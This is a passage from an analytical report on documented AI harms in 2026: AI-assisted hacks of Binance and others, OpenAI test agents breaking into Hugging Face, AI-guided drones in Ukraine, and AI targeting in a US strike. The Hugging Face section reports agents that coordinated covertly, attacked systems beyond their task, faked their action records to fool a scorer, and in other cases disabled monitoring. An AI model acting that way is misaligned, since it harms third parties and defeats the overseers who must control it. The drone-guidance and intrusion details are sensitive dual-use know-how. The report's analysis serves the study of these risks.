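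This is compatible with Binance's account, which also mentions only one step involving AI. Others attribute a larger role to AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI makes hacking "so much easier now", in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), but he was talking about hacking in general. Lee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the attackers' use of AI but thought it very likely, because they had beaten one of the world's best-defended exchanges. Yet North Korean hackers had been using fake job interviews for years before this theft, so its success is weak evidence of AI use. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, treats AI mainly as something that will soon make such thefts worse.

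Segal's argument is also limited, because the hackers may have used AI for steps that did not require it. They could have used a model to invent the fictitious company or write the malicious code, although there is no public evidence that they did.

By Binance's own account, an AI system contributed to the theft, which is a documented harm. It is less clear whether the theft would qualify for the AI Incident Database. The hackers may have been able to reach the two developers' computers some other way, in which case the internal tool only made the theft easier, so it would be misleading to add the whole $6.3 billion to a total for "AI-enabled crime".

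### What AI adds to an attack

The evidence is strongest that AI lets attackers work at a larger scale. GTG-1002 surveyed several targets at once, and the later groups gave dozens of tasks to agents working in parallel. An attacker who once needed a team for this can now attempt it with a few people or alone.

AI also saves time on technical work. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At Binance, the hackers spent more than four months getting into position, including time spent finding employees they could trick. Writing code faster does little to shorten that search, but AI might still help by letting hackers approach many more people at once.

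CyberScoop summarises the 2026 report as claiming that AI has removed the advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Some of the evidence is strong. Anthropic writes that ShinyHunters operators often left the details to the AI and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Other cases are less convincing because the people involved already had some expertise, and AI let them do more with it. Two members of the group in China were undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The lone activist had built a custom scanning program. Even with AI, some attackers made basic mistakes. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of his own server.

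Anthropic uses the word *uplift* for the difference between the harm an attacker does with AI and the harm the same attacker would have done without it. Its records cover only the harm done with AI. We don't know how many of the 30 organisations GTG-1002 would have broken into without AI, or how long it would have taken.

Researchers could run a controlled trial in which people of similar skill attack the same test networks, some with AI and some without, and compare their success rates and times. Including beginners would test the claim about skill directly. The results might not carry over fully to real networks, where defenders respond and victims behave unpredictably, so firms that investigate break-ins could also check whether the time between entry and theft has fallen and whether individual attackers now have more victims. They would need to account for the fact that the most capable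 hackers may have adopted AI first. The 80 to 90% figure would be easier to check, since Anthropic could let an independent investigator examine its records.

### What defenders gain

Anthropic justifies releasing models that can do this work by arguing that defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and it recommends AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses and responding to break-ins. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, since it sells such a model, but the basic point is sound because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it before an attacker exploits it.

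Binance had already invested heavily in AI defences. It credits more than 100 AI models with blocking $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they may overstate the losses prevented, because some of the blocked transfers may have been harmless. The systems protected customers from scams, which is a different task from securing the computers of the engineers who run the wallets. After the theft, Binance said it would spend more on AI-enabled detection.

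Attackers can adapt quickly as well. Once security products could detect a piece of malware, hackers used to have to rebuild it by hand. The Russian-speaking group used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". Defenders who look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying a whole database, should be less exposed than those who look for particular files.

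Unlike their customers, AI companies can defend against misuse by monitoring how people use a model on their servers and cutting off accounts. Anthropic did this with GTG-1002, but only after sustained activity. This defence works less well when attackers use stolen keys, because banning a key also cuts off its rightful owner. It does not work when attackers run a model on their own machines.

The Binance case also shows that attackers can get in through a company's own AI tools. Lee recommends giving each tool only the access its task requires, keeping permission to read data separate from permission to change it, and making sure that staff can disconnect the tool immediately. Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He says this would have stopped the fake-interview attack even if nobody had noticed it. He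 also wants employers to promise in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports running a malicious file during a job interview, since employees might otherwise keep quiet to avoid admitting that they were looking for another job.

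## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and the company took more than a week to realise that its agents were behind it.

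Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

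### How separate agents came to work together

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but let them fetch software packages from an internal store.

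Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep working for days. When agents got stuck, they looked for other ways to pass, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach.

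On 8 July one agent discovered that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

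The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. They also describe agents overwriting each other's work and making confident, wrong predictions from very little data.

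### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators inferred motives from that text. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models wanted the test's solutions. Hugging Face inferred the same in a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

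Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face might have the scorer's code or records of earlier test runs.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. These results differ less from OpenAI's first account than they appear to, because the same records could have served both purposes.

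The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### The damage and how the attack ended

On 10 July an agent found 14 working login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a flaw in how the platform processed uploaded datasets, and hundreds of other agents soon joined in. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They had also taken credentials for internal systems and altered a private repository, but the change never reached a live product. Their base for the attack was an application belonging to a customer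 of Modal, a cloud computing company.

The break-in did little harm to Hugging Face's customers. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and read some technical records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models. Most of the damage was the cleanup, in which the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

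Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the agents that carried out the attack. The Hugging Face staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

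The attack had lost much of its force by then. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

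On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, an alert about OpenAI's own systems finally exposed them. Agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face and linked the agents to the break-in. By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the research model.

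### What the agents wrote about the attack

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another had found the way into Hugging Face but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, because that would be social engineering. Such restraint was rare. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what others were doing, but none did.

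The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small trials. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The researchers found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

That last finding is less secure than the message counts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, gave them no access to the research model and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say they disclosed any important removals. The inquiry did not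 cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Other incidents and California's lawsuit

An OpenAI agent had also breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

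Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face attack still stands out for its size, and OpenAI said in late July that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large.

There may be many cases that the public has not heard about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a complaint against OpenAI on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27.

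Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about its safety practices. He is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and also argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to that conduct, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make the defendants surrender any profits from the conduct.

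OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, among other steps. The incidents at other companies support his point about the industry, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI overlooked its own alerts.

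Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer crime. He compares the break-in to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a student released in 1988 and that spread far beyond his control. The problem with the comparison is that the student released his program into other people's computers on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying, though poorly, to keep its agents contained.

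### Loss of control or a failure of containment

The lack of human intent also makes the case awkward for both sides of the debate over AI risk. The harm is documented and has a named victim, and OpenAI's decisions contributed to it, as people who put present harms first would expect. But its immediate cause was misalignment, the starting point of most arguments about extinction.

The break-in can be read as an early, small instance of loss of control, or as OpenAI's failure to contain agents that it had given hacking tasks and whose safeguards it had removed.

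| | Loss of control | Failure of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Where agents break out of bounds | In ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests | Almost only in hacking tests without safeguards |
| What they write about it | They recognise the limit and carry on | They take the break-in to be part of the job |
| What better isolation and monitoring achieve | Less damage, but the attempts continue | The problem largely goes away |
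| What happens when people cut them off | They hide or fight to get back in | They stop |

The evidence from ordinary tasks favours the loss-of-control reading. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed and tried to compromise the package store to reach them. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no such setting, so the agent took full control of its computer to do it. Training rewarded some of these tricks, and OpenAI found that they became more common as training went on. Boone reports a later example from the complaint, in which agents OpenAI was using internally proved able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

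OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to one weakness in one piece of software, so those instructions do not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, so the agents may have treated each other's messages like instructions. That would make the behaviour easier to correct, but it would still be misalignment.

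The evidence on safeguards is mixed. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task and found that the instructions and software its customers get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This supports the containment reading, though a company running tens of thousands of agents at once could still see some attacks, and at Hugging Face a single agent found the way in. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this is weaker evidence because the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

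The way the attack ended fits the containment reading best. Hugging Face stopped it by ordinary means, closing the flaw and cancelling the stolen credentials. Some agents that lost access wrote that they would wait, and one told the others that its route no longer worked. But this was a weak test of whether agents would resist a shutdown, because the main coordinators had already stopped running. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July agents running on a different model got in with keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind.

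Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it does not explain why they tried to. The break-in was not a loss of control under the narrow definition that Bengio and colleagues use, and it would count as a "deviation", the lowest level, on Apollo Research's scale. It supports one premise of the case for extinction risk, that capable agents may knowingly do what their developers did not want, but not the further premise that people could not stop them.

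Incidents after OpenAI's repairs should be more informative. If the containment reading is right, break-outs should become rare relative to the number of agents running, including on tasks unrelated to hacking. Outsiders can check this only if companies disclose all their incidents and how many agents they run, which is one reason the gap between 80 and 27 matters.

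## AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, drone attacks in Ukraine are deliberate. They use AI mainly for *terminal guidance*, in which software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target chosen by a human operator. Both armies have this software, and Ukraine now uses it widely. There is much less evidence for the use of *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A Ukrainian drone maker claims that such weapons killed Russian soldiers in 2024.

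### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

Most small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that carry explosives. The operator steers the drone into the target while watching live video from its camera. The video and steering commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy can cut the link by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the problem through dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that has flown several kilometres without trouble can therefore lose its link to its operator just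 before it strikes. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, and a lorry at 50 km/h moves 28 metres in two seconds.

Terminal guidance removes the need for a link during the final approach:

1. The operator flies the drone to within sight of the target but stays outside the jammed zone.
2. The operator marks the target on the video image and hands over control.
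3. Image-recognition software on the drone's own small computer follows the marked object from one frame to the next, while a second program turns its position in the picture into steering commands.
4. The drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres without needing a signal.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this, consisting of a camera and a small circuit board, for about $50 to $100. Another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, also helps with jamming earlier in the flight. It lets the operator lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed area and can regain the signal on the other side. If the signal lasts through the final approach, the operator can still make small corrections, such as aiming at the thinnest armour on a tank.

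### From remote control to autonomous weapons

| Degree of autonomy | Who finds the target | Who approves the strike | Who steers at the end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Operator | Operator | Operator | Ordinary FPV drone |
| Terminal guidance | Operator | Operator | Software | VGI-9 |
| Target recognition | Software suggests | Operator | Software | Ukraine's ZIR kit, used with an operator |
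| Autonomous weapon | Software | Nobody, after launch | Software | The drones allegedly tested near Chasiv Yar |

Terminal guidance keeps a human in the loop, but the operator approves the strike some time before impact. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 4 seconds to cover 100 metres and 36 seconds to cover 1,000. If jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot call off the strike during that time, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

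The technical step from target recognition to an autonomous weapon can be small. The ZIR kit detects infantry and vehicles and locks on to them from a kilometre away. Its maker told CSIS that a drone with the kit could also receive a mission in advance, then find and destroy targets inside a set zone without any communication. Once the software can do that, the remaining safeguard is a requirement that it wait for the operator's approval.

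The Fourth Law treats terminal guidance as the first of five steps to full autonomy. The next four are dropping a bomb and returning, finding targets automatically, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing without a pilot. The company hopes that a pilot will eventually only need to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

News reports can make this progress look faster than it is, because Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle. In December 2024, Ukraine carried out its first fully unmanned assault, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones to attack Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, but people operated the machines by remote control.

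### How much guidance raises the hit rate

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each drone independently has the same probability *p* of hitting, the expected number of drones per hit is 1/*p*, or 5 to 10 drones without guidance and about 1.25 to 1.4 with it. This is close to CSIS's statement that units can often use one or two drones on a target where they once needed eight or nine.

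Guidance is also cheap relative to what it saves. If it added $100 to the price of an unguided drone and raised the hit rate from 20% to 75%, it would lower the cost per hit for any drone that originally cost more than about $36. An army would then have little financial reason to do without it.

The figures come from interviews, not from a count of flights. CSIS writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. A fair test would send guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming. CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from a starting rate of 10% the improvement would be seven or eight times.

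The comparison also depends on the operator's skill. Highly skilled operators hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so they needed two or three drones per hit, and guidance roughly halves that number. Guidance helps beginners far more, and CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

The term "hit" is also loose. Operators told CSIS that guided drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means they hit the tank, but not necessarily where the explosion would destroy it.

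The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one jammer can defeat every unguided drone sent against the same target. Suppose half the targets have a jammer, and the hit rate is 5% against those and 25% against the rest. The average hit rate of 15% suggests about seven drones per target, but the true average is 12, because the protected targets take 20 drones each and the others take four. The simple arithmetic may therefore understate how much guidance helps where jamming is uneven.

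### From unreliable prototypes to wide use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with image recognition for almost two years and considered the technology still "raw". It worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but quadcopters lost moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

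That is hard to reconcile with the CSIS study from earlier the same year, which gives an average recognition distance of one kilometre in combat. The systems may have had different cameras, and a company showing its product to researchers has reason to present its better results. The manufacturer's account was probably closer to what front-line units ordinarily experienced in 2025. Both armies were then turning to a simpler answer to jamming, an FPV drone that needs no AI because its operator controls it through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block.

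A year later, Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine's short-range FPV drones had begun receiving AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. "Middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front, followed in 2026. This is consistent with the institute's earlier assessment if most of the adoption came in the second half of 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2026) for 30 May likewise reported that Ukraine's mid-range strikes were disrupting Russian logistics from occupied Luhansk to Crimea.

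It is less clear how much of that success is due to AI. An analyst quoted in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives some credit for Ukraine's better position to improved use of drones but much more to coordination between drones, infantry and artillery. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still described AI as unable to replace the operator fully.

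Russia's Lancet-3, a drone that circles and then dives onto a target, had image recognition by late 2023. Footage from January 2024 showed one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that follows a target its operator has chosen.

The Institute for the Study of War also described a more autonomous Russian drone, which flew in groups of two to six with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise each other. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day by May 2025. The drone reportedly selected its own targets and needed nobody to authorise the strike, which would make it an autonomous weapon. But Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the same institute, later said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and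 Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still had to determine the target and that automatic decision-making was something "we're not really seeing". Two developers in Ukraine's National Guard were interviewed for the same article. One thought both sides already had the full capability but did not use it widely, and the other thought nobody had made it reliable.

Ukrainian claims need the same caution. In May 2025 the minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "mothership" drone that he said could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was, because it was still being tested.

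### The claimed autonomous killings near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

In Kokhanovskyy's account, the army sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself. There was no video link. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple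 of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons by the usual definition. People chose the area and the time but not the victims, as they do when they lay a minefield. The drones could not receive an order to stop, and nobody was watching to notice a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

The evidence is thin, though. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and the accounts in Tom's Hardware and Small Wars Journal include no footage, military unit or exact date. The later flight could show that soldiers were dead but not what had killed them, because there was heavy fighting in the area. Recordings from the ten drones could settle this if they exist, but a drone that explodes on impact without transmitting anything may leave no record of what its software selected.

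Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the claim. He makes drones, wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that will need a person only at the last step. His claim is unconfirmed but plausible. Everything he describes was technically possible in 2024, since a drone that attacks everything in an area needs far less ability to distinguish targets than one that must tell soldiers from civilians.

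Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and has supported resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. Sources differ on what its own ban covers. Small Wars Journal describes a prohibition on AI in the final stage of interception, which, read literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine is buying in bulk. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits Ukraine's practice better. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so the limits of the ban may be unclear even to the people who must follow it. Other officials at the embassy's event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

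An academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred from the episode that keeping humans in the loop must be more effective militarily. That is possible, but the ban could also explain why the army did not repeat the test.

An earlier claim of this kind came from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, among the weapons used against Khalifa Haftar's troops as they retreated from Tripoli government forces in 2020. The panel described the drone as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or establish that the drone had been in autonomous mode during an attack, but many news reports took its account to mean that an autonomous drone had killed someone. The drone's maker, STM, replied that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a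 button.

Neither the Libyan nor the Ukrainian case meets the standard for a documented harm from an autonomous weapon, which would take evidence both that someone was killed and that software chose the target. Outside investigators described the weapon in Libya, but nobody who had used it explained how they did so. Someone from the defence industry has described an autonomous attack in Ukraine in detail, but no outside investigator has checked the account.

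### Civilian casualties and what AI adds

Drones kill civilians, and the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine count the victims of short-range drones separately. Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives their total for February 2022 to April 2025. UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* give more recent monthly figures.

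| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | At least 395 | 2,635 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 222 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| July 2026 | At least 111 | 710 |

In July 2026 the monitors recorded 821 civilian casualties from short-range drones, the most in any month up to then. That is more than a quarter of the total from these drones in the first three years and two months of the full-scale war. But short-range drones caused only 27% of civilian casualties that month, while long-range missiles and drones caused 38% and air strikes caused most of the rest. Civilian casualties from all weapons rose 37% in the first half of the year, to 1,396 killed and 7,978 injured, and UN in Ukraine (2026) attributes the rise largely to Russia's long-range attacks.

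These figures do not separate drones with AI guidance from those without it. Casualties from short-range drones rose as guidance spread, but that is weak evidence that guidance caused the increase. Up to April 2025, 89% of the victims were in Ukrainian-controlled territory that Russian forces had attacked. Explaining the increase therefore requires knowing how widely Russia uses AI guidance, but the clearest reports of wide use are about Ukraine's use.

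Russia also extended the reach of its drones in two ways that do not depend on AI. From January 2026 it fitted drones with Starlink satellite terminals on a large scale, which increased the range of its FPV drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine and SpaceX, which runs Starlink, worked to cut off the terminals, and by late February this was disrupting Russian drone operations. But on 25 February a Russian fibre-optic drone reached the outskirts of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, for the first time, as Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 26, 2026* (2026) records.

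AI guidance probably adds most to attacks on targets that have jammers. If it raises the hit rate against such a target from 15% to 75%, then 60 of every 75 hits, or 80%, would not have happened with the same number of drones without it. Guidance makes less difference against a family car, which usually has no jammer, because an operator who wants to hit it can often keep the video link to the end. But jamming across a whole sector of the front also shields the civilians who live there, and guidance weakens that protection.

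Many of the attacks also involve a human choice that software does not explain. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) takes its title from the experience of civilians near the front. When an operator can see on live video that a person is a civilian and strikes anyway, the operator is responsible for the crime, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent it. Terminal guidance would make such an attack more likely to succeed, and shorter training would let more people carry one out.

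Other harms would come from the AI itself. The software can lose the marked target and steer the drone into something else, as happened with the Lancet-3, or mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. An attack without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video, so investigators could not tell whether it was lawful or who was responsible.

### Whether guidance reduces mistakes

CSIS argues that AI can reduce human error. Operators work under fire, often exhausted, with poor video and a few seconds to act. Software does not get tired, and it can pick out some decoys and camouflaged vehicles that people miss. Better aim also means fewer stray explosions. At a hit rate of 10 to 20%, four to nine drones miss for every one that hits. At 70 to 80%, fewer than one misses for every two that hit. Some of the drones that miss land harmlessly in fields, but near a town each one endangers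 people on the ground.

This argument applies to steering errors but not to identification errors, because terminal guidance takes the drone to whatever the operator marked. If the operator mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, guidance makes it more likely that the drone will hit the ambulance.

Only target recognition could reduce identification errors, and the evidence on it is mixed. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is hard to interpret because a model's certainty score can differ from how often it is right.

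For civilians, how often the software marks something as a target when it isn't one matters more than how often it overlooks a tank, which is mainly a military problem. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar paint scheme could change the false-alarm rate. Ukraine's defence ministry has a separate set of test images that can measure it, but CSIS gives no results from them. CSIS does give a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that detects incoming drones and missiles by sound. A false alarm from Zvook may waste an air-defence crew's time, but the same error in a weapon that attacked without approval could kill someone.

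Even perfect object recognition would not always show whether a target may lawfully be attacked. ZIR can tell a minivan from a tank, but both soldiers and fleeing families travel in minivans. The laws of war forbid attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but they look much like soldiers who are still fighting. An operator with a working video link has at least some chance of noticing the difference.

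## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used AI to help officers decide what to bomb. This kind of software, called a *decision-support system*, gathers intelligence and proposes options, such as targets, but unlike an autonomous weapon it leaves the decision to people. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence published since points to an old error in an American intelligence database. Many people had immediately suspected AI, and the speed it made possible may have left officers less time to find the error.

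### What Maven and Claude do

The American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works now. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. An officer selects a target on the screen, and the software proposes which unit should attack it, from what direction and with which weapon. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

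Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, but reports conflict about its role. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that Claude partly powers the American version. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's role more narrowly, as scanning and summarising documents.

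These accounts may describe the same system at different levels of detail. A model that only summarises intelligence reports can still influence which sites move up a target list. But none of the accounts shows that Claude handled the Minab target, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

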